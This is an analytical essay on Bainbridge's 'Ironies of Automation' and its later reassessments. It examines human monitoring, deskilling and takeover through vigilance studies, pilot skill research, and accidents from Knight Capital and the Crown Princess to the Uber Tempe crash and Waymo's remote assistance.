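# Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" and its reassessments: skill, monitoring and takeover in modern autonomous systems

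## What Bainbridge argued in 1983

Automation gives machines work that people used to do, such as holding a chemical process at the right temperature or keeping an aircraft on course. A human operator usually still supervises the machine and steps in when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating most of a job can make the operator's remaining part harder. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published the five-page paper in *Automatica*, a control engineering journal. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

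Bainbridge's paper appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. Investigators found that operator errors had contributed to the accident, and managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators. In a later tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counts Bainbridge among the researchers who explained why such systems would make matters worse, and judges that the problems she described remain unresolved.

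Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that leads to the direct opposite of what one would expect. Her main example is the designer who tries to eliminate operators because they seem unreliable and inefficient. Designers make errors too, and she noted that these can be a major source of operating trouble, although people who had collected figures on them were reluctant to publish. The operator also still has to do whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose those tasks to suit a person or to fit together, and often nobody has thought much about how to help the operator do them.

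The operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either call someone more experienced or take over. Bainbridge gave three reasons why this is hard, which concern skill, attention and logic. They are easy to confuse, but they rest on different kinds of evidence.

### Skill

A person who takes over a process needs manual skill to stabilise it and knowledge to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge argued that both fade when a machine does the work. For manual skill, she cited studies of operators moving a process from one steady level to another, known as a step change. Experienced operators made very few actions, and the output moved quickly and smoothly to the new level. With inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target. She wrote that without practice people lose, above all, their fine sense of timing and of gain (how large an action to take).

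Suppose a controller fails after an operator has spent two years watching it. The plant is invented, but the steps are Bainbridge's. A vessel is too cold, and its temperature responds to the steam valve only after a few minutes. When he was in practice, the operator would have opened the valve by about the right amount and eased it back before the temperature reached its target, without waiting to see the effect of each move. Engineers call this open-loop control. Now he opens the valve, sees nothing happen and opens it further. When the heat from both moves arrives, the temperature overshoots. He then cuts back too hard and the process begins to oscillate, with each correction adding to his workload.

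The operator also has to work out what is wrong, since he probably would not have had to take over unless the plant already had a fault. The swinging temperature could come from a sticking valve or from his own clumsy corrections, and he cannot tell which from the readings. An operator who is in practice knows roughly what his actions should do, so a different result points to a fault, but this operator no longer knows what to expect. Takeover, the passing of control from the machine to the person, therefore requires someone more skilled and less busy than average, while automation tends to leave operators less skilled and busier.

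Knowledge of the process also fades with disuse, because people retrieve knowledge from long-term memory more easily the more often they use it. Bainbridge gave the example of a school subject that her readers had passed an exam in and ignored ever since. She added that this kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises leaves people with facts that they neither fully understand nor remember when they need them. She therefore worried about later generations of operators. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 were former manual operators who relied on skills they had built up beforehand, but their successors would never have had the chance to develop those skills. The usual word for this is deskilling, which covers both losing a skill and failing to acquire it because a machine does the work that would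 exercise it.

Deskilling also affects how people feel about their job. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. In her view, one of the worst kinds of job is very boring and very responsible, but gives people no opportunity to gain or keep the abilities that the responsibility demands.

Bainbridge wrote that a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one. In 1983 this was a plausible inference from what psychologists knew about practice and memory, but she cited no study that followed the same people before and after automation. The step-change studies compared novices with experienced operators.

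### Attention

Bainbridge argued that even the job of only watching an automatic system and calling a supervisor if it fails is hard. Citing experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the source being watched. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible". Operators also stop checking a machine properly when it has run acceptably for a long time, a habit now known as automation complacency. Managers sometimes try to enforce attention by making the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

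An operator who notices a fault may still lack the current knowledge of the plant needed to deal with it. Operators in manual control keep a running mental picture of the plant, which Bainbridge called working storage. It consists less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions already made, including what the operator intends to do next. Building this picture takes time, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who must suddenly take over from an automatic system gets no such period, and has to act on minimal information until there has been time to check and think. Researchers describe people in this position as out of the loop, meaning that they lack current knowledge of the system because they have not been controlling it. In an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, which Strauch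 describes, people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one.

### Do Mackworth's experiments support the word "impossible"?

In 1943, Britain's air force commissioned Mackworth to find out why radar operators on aircraft were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He built a laboratory version of the task, the Clock Test. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one every second, and observers had to report its occasional skips (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*). Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between.

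*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually for the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Shalev reports that the half-hour break restored performance completely, and that a single telephone message after an hour, urging the observer to try harder, sharply improved it. Warning people that an aircraft on a second display was about to enter a danger zone, where they should expect more signals, made no difference. Despite these recoveries, Shalev interprets the results much as Bainbridge did, and concludes that people cannot sustain performance over long periods.

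That is hard to reconcile with *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972), which pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that detection fell by an average of about 10 percentage points. Half of the loss came within 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. Teichner acknowledged that his data were poor. Few experimenters had measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, so he had to estimate the starting level from the best score in the first half-hour. Some tasks also produced much larger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes. The losses were especially large when observers had to follow a continuously sweeping clock hand, and he left those results out of the average. Even so, a typical observer at the end of a watch still detected most of what they had detected at the start.

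Displays closer to those of an automated control room gave Bainbridge's claim even less support. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) describes experiments for the US Air Force in which people watched simulated aircraft symbols for three hours and reported when a letter G turned into an F. The changed letter stayed on the screen for 20 seconds, whereas Mackworth's skip lasted only a moment. People detected virtually every change, though their responses slowed over the session. Adams thought this slowing probably mattered little in practice for most systems.

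Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, came closer still to Bainbridge's case. They told 48 students that the signal on a mock air traffic display, the number 999 in an aircraft's altitude field, meant a malfunction that the computer had failed to detect. Each student watched for two hours and saw 40 signals, which stayed on screen for up to a minute. The students missed only one of the 1,920 signals. Responses slowed over the session only for students watching 16 aircraft, rather than 4 or 8, mainly because their slowest responses became slower. In an earlier experiment by Howell, Johnston and Goldstein, which Thackray and colleagues summarise, average response time on the most crowded display rose from 8 to 22 seconds. A delay like that may hardly matter in a slow chemical process, but in a fast one it could be as bad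 as missing the signal.

Psychologists also disagree about what declines. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, which is usually measured by d′, the distance between the average signal and the average non-signal as the observer perceives them, divided by their standard deviation. Or they may perceive as well as ever but demand more evidence before reporting a signal. *Vigilance and Target Detection* favours the second explanation for many tasks, perhaps because people learn during the watch how rare signals are. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found real losses of sensitivity in a wide range of tasks, but *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, notes that the finding is again in dispute, partly because observers in these studies raise so few false alarms. If the second explanation is right, it fits Bainbridge's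 remark about operators who stop checking a reliable machine, since they have learned that it seldom fails.

So "impossible" is too strong, because the experiments show a decline that is often modest, depends heavily on the display, and can be undone by a break. But they don't show that monitoring is safe. Signals in these experiments came many times an hour, while a serious plant fault may come once in several years, and people detect fewer signals as signals become rarer. A plant where missing one fault in ten would be unacceptable needs an alarm as well as a human monitor.

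### Logic

Bainbridge's remaining argument was that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", and it would hold even for an operator who never got bored or out of practice. The company installed the automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly. If designers can specify a decision fully, a computer can make it faster than an operator, taking more factors into account and applying the criteria more exactly. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the computer has the task because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for that judgement either.

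"Impossible" is better justified here, because the conclusion follows from the reasons for automating and needs no experiment. But the conclusion applies only to checking while the process runs, and only to decisions that people could not have made well themselves. It also does not account for cases where a result is easier to judge than to produce. An operator who could never calculate the best heating schedule for a vessel can still see that the vessel is overheating. How much of the argument applies to a given system depends on how many of the system's errors an operator can recognize this way, and how early.

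### The remedies and their limits

Bainbridge considered several remedies and found a difficulty with nearly all of them. For rare events that somebody must notice quickly, she recommended automatic alarms with sound, and if necessary alarms on the alarms. But the operator will not be watching the alarm system closely either, so its failure might go unnoticed. Large numbers of flashing red lights also confuse people. Displaying the correct target values beside the actual ones helps in principle, but an operator who expects no failure will not look at them, and a computer that can work out the targets could also do the comparison. She also rejected using artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system.

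Automatic shutdown is the straightforward response to a failure when stopping is simple and cheap, but some systems, such as aircraft in flight, cannot stop. When a failure leaves several minutes to think, a person can deal with it by hand. When it develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For failures of intermediate speed, operators could gain time with responses practised so often that they need no thought, provided the training covers every category of failure.

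Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skill by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She evidently expected some managers to find this laughable, and recommended simulator practice as the alternative. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but training fast and accurate reactions requires an expensive one that closely matches the plant. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies. Written procedures cannot replace this training, because they do not cover every case and the operator has to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

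Bainbridge also proposed changes to the machine. A good automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so she wanted controllers that also watch for unusual changes in process variables and that fail obviously. She thought graceful degradation, in which performance worsens little by little, was the wrong aim for a computer that a person has to monitor, although engineers often praise it. If operators must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods they can understand and work at a pace they can follow, even if this sacrifices some of the efficiency that justified the automation.

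Bainbridge thought that computer help was sometimes useful. In one study she cited, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, pilots planned more deeply in an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think. However, people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in working them out.

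Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in controlling the plant and thinking about it as part of their ordinary work. If they almost never have to intervene, they get hardly any, and the plant's owner has to provide that experience in some other way.

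## The reassessments of 2012 and 2018 and the accidents behind them

The two best-known reassessments of Bainbridge's paper draw on failures in working systems, whereas she cited no specific accidents. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, revisited the original ironies and looked for them in case studies from three domains where technology plays a critical role. They found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained. They concluded that the more people depend on technology, the more they need skilled and well-practised staff as the last line of defence.

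Baxter and colleagues also described a new irony in cloud computing, where companies rent computing power over the internet. Cheaper computing can lead to less dependable systems when developers bypass company procedures. This is an irony in Bainbridge's sense, although it has little to do with monitoring or takeover. The team acknowledged that they relied on published or reported cases, which made it hard to tell how widespread the problems were.

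### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A year later, Baxter and Cartlidge (2013) applied Bainbridge's argument to high-frequency trading in *Flying by the seat of their pants*. In this kind of trading, computers buy and sell shares, often holding them for only a fraction of a second. Baxter and Cartlidge pointed out that a person needs 150 to 200 milliseconds to respond to a simple sound or light. The fastest trades took about 10 microseconds, so a system could make tens of thousands of trades before anyone reacted. One of their examples was Knight Capital, an American firm that began trading with new software on 1 August 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

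Baxter and Cartlidge thought Knight had probably released its test software by mistake. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which the US financial regulator issued after their paper appeared, instead attributes the accident to a technician's failure to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. Knight had since moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and had never retested the function. The server therefore kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. The SEC put the final loss at more than $460 million.

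Nobody could have reacted fast enough to stop the first trades, but that does not explain why the trading went on for 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. It also did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. In the hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The system kept trading while the technicians looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then malfunctioned in the same way as the eighth.

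Most of the delay came from diagnosing the fault. Staff could have disconnected the system from the market to limit the loss before they understood the fault, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do that. Continuing to trade cost about $10 million a minute, so this was a case for the automatic shutdown that Bainbridge recommended wherever stopping costs little. The incident is weaker evidence for deskilling, because nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that anyone at Knight had lost a skill through disuse.

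### The *Crown Princess*

Strauch's reassessment appeared online in 2017 and in print in 2018. He had retired from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and had taken part in several of the investigations he discusses. His most detailed example of a failed takeover involves the cruise ship *Crown Princess*, which left Port Canaveral, Florida, for New York on 18 July 2006 with 4,545 people on board.

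The NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008) reconstructs the accident almost second by second. About an hour after departure the crew switched to automatic steering, and the ship soon began to swing from side to side of its course. "We're wandering all over the place," the captain said. The ship was moving fast in fairly shallow water. The sea was calm, but the steering system was on a setting meant for bad weather, which tolerates larger swings. An alarm sounded because the rudder had reached its limit of 5°. The staff captain, who was second in command, raised the limit to 10°, which made the swings worse, according to Strauch. The two captains then left the bridge, leaving a 27-year-old second officer in charge.

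Within about two minutes the ship was turning left at nearly 20° per minute. The second officer switched off the automatic steering and took the wheel. He meant to turn it right but turned it 10° left, and later could not explain why. A few seconds later he turned the wheel to the right. A colleague warned him that the rudders were still to the left, and he answered that he was turning right, but then turned the wheel 30° left. The rudders moved only about 3° per second and the ship responded more slowly still, so he was seeing the effects of commands he had already reversed. Over the next half-minute he swung the wheel as far as 30° right and 45° left.

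The rate of turn reached 80° per minute, four times the rate that had alarmed him, and the ship leaned 24° to one side. Water and people spilled out of the swimming pools, and furniture slid across the cabins. The accident injured 298 people, 14 of them seriously. The staff captain ran back to the bridge and turned the wheel hard to the right, and the ship was level again about three minutes after the takeover.

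Strauch writes that the officer's actions followed Bainbridge's predictions "almost precisely". They produced the growing oscillation she described, but her main explanation for it, the loss of manual skill, fits less well. The officer had just come from a ship in Alaskan waters, where crews mostly steered by hand. He lacked experience with the automatic system. He had taken a three-day course two years earlier, and told investigators that he had not worked with such a system until he joined the *Crown Princess*, 11 days before the accident. He had seen the ship wander, and said he had suggested going back to hand steering, but according to Strauch he did not know what settings the captains had chosen. In that sense he was out of the loop, so he could not tell why the ship was turning. The NTSB named his wheel commands as the probable cause, and listed the captains' settings and the crew's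 inadequate training as contributing factors.

### Three crews that missed their airspeed

An autothrottle adjusts an aircraft's engine power to hold a speed the pilots have selected. Strauch compares three landings in which the crew relied on an autothrottle and failed to notice in time that the speed was wrong. The speeds given for these landings are from Strauch.

| Accident | Selected speed | Actual speed | What the autothrottle did |
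|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1984 (DC-10) | 155 knots | about 185 knots | Malfunctioned |
| Amsterdam, 2009 (Boeing 737) | 144 knots | 107 knots | Malfunctioned |
| San Francisco, 2013 (Boeing 777) | 132 knots | about 112 knots | Stopped controlling speed, as designed |

The DC-10 landed too fast in New York and ran off the runway, causing only minor injuries. Its crew had good reason to check the autothrottle, which had recently malfunctioned several times. The Amsterdam crash killed nine people and the San Francisco crash killed three. No equipment failed in San Francisco. The autothrottle stopped controlling speed after the pilots reduced thrust by hand. Only a small change on a display showed this, and Boeing had not told its customers that it could happen. The airline also discouraged its pilots from flying manually even occasionally, the opposite of what Bainbridge advised.

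Automation complacency explains these accidents better than the vigilance decrement, which is a poor fit because a crew on approach is busy. The pilots had handed one task to a machine and stopped checking it while they attended to others. In San Francisco, they also misunderstood what the machine was doing.

An audible warning might have helped these crews, but an alarm is only useful if people interpret it correctly. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst in Michigan and set off alarms in a control room in Edmonton, Canada. The operators thought the alarms came from a gap in the flow of oil, which can form where a pipeline rises and falls with the land. Such a gap is fixed by raising the pressure, so they ran the pumps for almost an hour and a half in total, which pushed more oil out through the break. The supervisors they called in agreed with the diagnosis. Nobody corrected it for more than 17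 hours, until an employee at the site called. By then more than 800,000 gallons had escaped.

### Strauch's new ironies

Bainbridge expected automation to erode the skills of good operators. Strauch adds that it can hide the weak skills of operators who were never good. His example is the captain of a small airliner that crashed on approach to Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. He had failed his first flight examination as a first officer and his first as a captain, both times partly because of trouble with instrument approaches. A training director at another airline told Strauch that only about 2 percent of its pilots failed such examinations. Afterwards, the captain usually let the autopilot fly these approaches, but on this aircraft the pilot still had to control the speed. He managed this when he could see outside, as he could on all his flights in at least the 90 days before the accident. On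 the night of the accident, in cloud and light snow, he let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled.

Another new irony is that designers add functions faster than companies can train people to use them. A 2013 US Federal Aviation Administration review of cockpit automation found that pilots often "train themselves" during ordinary flights. Strauch thinks this is largely because training costs money and brings in no revenue. An operator can therefore be fully qualified on a system without understanding all of it. On the *Crown Princess*, the captain relied on the staff captain's knowledge of the steering system, and the staff captain knew less than he believed. The system's manual ran to 293 pages, and neither international rules nor the ship's country of registration required officers to be trained on the system.

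Strauch's least convincing addition is the irony that known errors recur. He argues that aviation authorities publish detailed accident reports and airlines around the world read them, yet crews made the same mistake with the autothrottle in 1984, 2009 and 2013. Three accidents in about 30 years cannot show that the industry failed to learn without a count of the landings in which crews noticed a wrong speed. The errors were also only broadly similar, because two crews missed a malfunction and the third missed a mode change that nobody had taught them about.

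Strauch does not expect anyone to resolve the ironies. No developer can yet guarantee a system free of unexpected faults, so regulators, companies and the public will keep demanding that a person be available to step in, and the difficulties Bainbridge described will remain as long as that person is required. The argument is sound where a human backup is demanded, but it does not apply to a system that can bring itself to a safe stop without one. Strauch suggests that it may be more reasonable to ask how well people have managed the ironies and how safely automated systems now run.

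### Which skills pilots keep

Accident reports rarely show whether a pilot's skills had faded, because nobody had measured them beforehand. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, varying which automatic systems were on. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

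The pilots' hand-eye skills had mostly held up. Only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, turned off. With both off, the 16 pilots still stayed on course almost every time, and they did not make speed or altitude errors significantly more often than with full automation.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. None practised navigating without the flight computer. Fifteen could still tune a radio beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven misplaced the point at which a pilot must abandon the landing if the runway is not in sight, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

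The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument faults and then introduced those faults. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong but often did not work out what. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised puzzling faults in their regular training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones. Bainbridge had warned about this when she argued for teaching general strategies.

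Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep these skills depends on whether they follow what the automation is doing or let their thoughts drift. This is a hypothesis, because the study had 16 pilots and did not experimentally control their attention. The correlations could also arise because less able pilots find it harder to concentrate.

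A more basic limitation of the study is that the researchers did not test the same pilots before their years of automated flying. They inferred from the pilots' accounts of their original training that skills had faded. An experiment they cite, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer in 1971, did measure the same people twice. These pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months, after which their hand-eye skills were largely intact but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. The pattern is the same, but the cause was a complete break from flying rather than years of automated flying.

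These studies support Bainbridge's claims about knowledge and diagnosis more than her claims about manual control. They do not quite refute the latter, because Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot strayed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, and a pilot could lose some of the fine timing she described and stay within those limits. Still, a few minutes of hand-flying would mainly exercise the skill that experienced pilots retain longer. These pilots have more need to practise navigating and finding faults without the computer's help.

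### Fewer accidents

Strauch acknowledges that accidents became rarer as automation spread, although they should arguably have become more common if it makes the operator's job so much harder. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. When he wrote, the most recent fatal airliner crashes there had been in 2009 and 2013, and accidents at refineries and nuclear power stations had also become less frequent. He credits more reliable equipment, better procedures, oversight and training, and automation itself, in the form of automatic warnings of high ground and other aircraft.

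Bainbridge's argument is compatible with this record, because the number of accidents depends on both how often a system fails and how often its operators fail to recover it. Suppose an older system fails once every 1,000 hours and its operators miss 20 percent of the failures. In 10,000 hours, two of its ten failures go unrecovered. Suppose a newer system fails once every 10,000 hours, but its operators are out of practice and miss 80 percent, for an average of 0.8 unrecovered failures over the same period. The newer system's operators are four times as likely to miss a failure, as Bainbridge would predict, but the system is still more than twice as safe.

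Whether this reasoning holds depends on how good the operators were to begin with. People who miss 20 percent of failures can get at most five times worse, so a machine that fails a tenth as often must be safer. But if the original operators missed only 1 percent, the older system would have had 0.1 unrecovered failures in 10,000 hours. The newer one would have 0.2 even if its operators missed only 20 percent, making it more dangerous. The calculation must also include any new kinds of failure that the automation introduces, such as the unnoticed change of mode in San Francisco, and it treats every failure as equally harmful.

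Strauch's cases show convincingly how a takeover can go wrong, but not how often it does. He chose them because they ended in accidents, so people failed to recover in every one, whichever system they were using. To work out how often takeovers fail, researchers would also need records of the occasions when a crew noticed the wrong speed and corrected it. Some of this information may already exist, since Strauch reports that airlines and shipping companies now analyse recorder data from ordinary journeys to look for problems before they cause an accident.

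## Drivers and doctors working with AI

Automated driving gives ordinary car owners a job similar to that of the trained pilots and ship's officers in Strauch's cases. Its difficulty depends on what the system leaves to the driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into levels. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and correct any mistake. At Level 3 the driver may look away under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but must take over when the car requests it. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as a mapped city, and must be able to bring itself to a safe stop. Level 2 therefore tests Bainbridge's claim about watching, and Level 3 tests her claim about takeover. At Level 4 the people in the car should not have to do either task.

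### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber wanted the car to drive itself on mapped routes, but kept an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene in an emergency, which in practice was the job of a Level 2 driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events.

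| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian, classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision, held back the brakes for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
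| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm, planned a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the steering wheel |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, the software discarded the record of her movement. It kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane.

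Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator could take control during that second, but she got no alert that it had begun. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. It could no longer do so, and therefore did not brake hard even to reduce the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

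The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

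The vigilance decrement explains little here, because the show was already playing before the car reached a public road. Deskilling doesn't explain much either, because the operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and her training had covered pedestrians who cross in the wrong place. She could also take over in response to an alarm. About 19 minutes before the crash, one sounded because the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But such an alarm depends on the system recognising its own failure, which in this case happened 1.2 seconds before impact.

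Uber had made inattention more likely and more dangerous. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera faced the operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a violation. Even so, in less than a year they had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash, and judged that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or controlled it.

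Volvo had also equipped the car with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Bainbridge had recommended a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds, but this car had one only when a person was driving. Uber has since made Volvo's braking available in automated mode, put a second person back in the car and begun monitoring operators' attention in real time.

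### Taking over on request

A Level 3 driver does not have to notice the danger but must respond quickly and well to a request to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 drivers in a motorway simulator and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Those who had been reading were generally slower, and their times varied more.

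People respond faster under pressure, but not necessarily well. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, gave simulator drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those given 5 seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse. A takeover also continues after the driver takes the wheel. In *Transition to manual*, another simulator study, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed back control. This resembles Bainbridge's account of operators who need time to rebuild their picture of the process before they can control it well.

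United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems generally require the car to wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop automatically. The automatic stop is essential to the design because 10 seconds would be enough for a typical driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment to take the wheel, but not for the slowest, and Merat and colleagues' drivers would still have been steering unsteadily.

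Real takeovers may go worse than simulated ones. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that people respond faster if they have already been through a takeover in the same experiment. A car owner may go months without a takeover request before getting one. However, these experiments do not test deskilling, because they measure what happens after a short period of automated driving rather than after years of it.

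Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, called the general problem the "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. The takeover studies support the claim that people lose track of what is going on, but they mostly compare warning times and distractions, not more and less reliable cars. The Tempe crash suggests that people can stop watching even a machine that isn't very reliable, since this one had disengaged less than 20 minutes earlier. The conundrum can be true even while the number of crashes falls, as in the earlier calculation of failures and missed recoveries.

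### Does removing the driver remove the irony?

Waymo runs Level 4 taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own comparison, covering more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and in 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that the software and the cars keep changing, so data from older miles may be weak evidence about today's system.

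An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction varied widely by city, from 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles to only 35 percent in San Francisco. Even the San Francisco reduction is large, and it is hard to see how a person in the driver's seat with nothing to do would have produced it.

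Waymo's driverless cars have done less well on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's motor vehicle regulator barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo had already suspended its freeway service after similar incidents in May and made corrections, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The company says the latest incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It has paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who have much the same job as the operator in Tempe.

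Strauch expected regulators and the public to keep demanding that a person be available to step in. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets, which counts against that prediction, at least if the person has to be in the car. But the company still has people who help remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. They do not continuously watch the cars or drive them. When a car's software has high uncertainty about a situation, it sends a worker a question and can accept or reject the advice it gets back. Only a response team based in the United States can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

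This arrangement avoids the long, uneventful watch, but the worker joins a situation already under way, without the time that Bainbridge's plant operators took to get a feel for the process before a shift. In Texas in January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus. When other vehicles passed the bus, the car sent the worker a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo's software could have rejected the advice, but a car that requests help because it cannot judge the signals has little basis for overruling the answer, which is Bainbridge's logical problem with the roles reversed.

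Remote workers who only answer the car's questions also cannot catch mistakes the car has not detected. Bad advice is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the school bus violations. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether a software repair had fixed the fault. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

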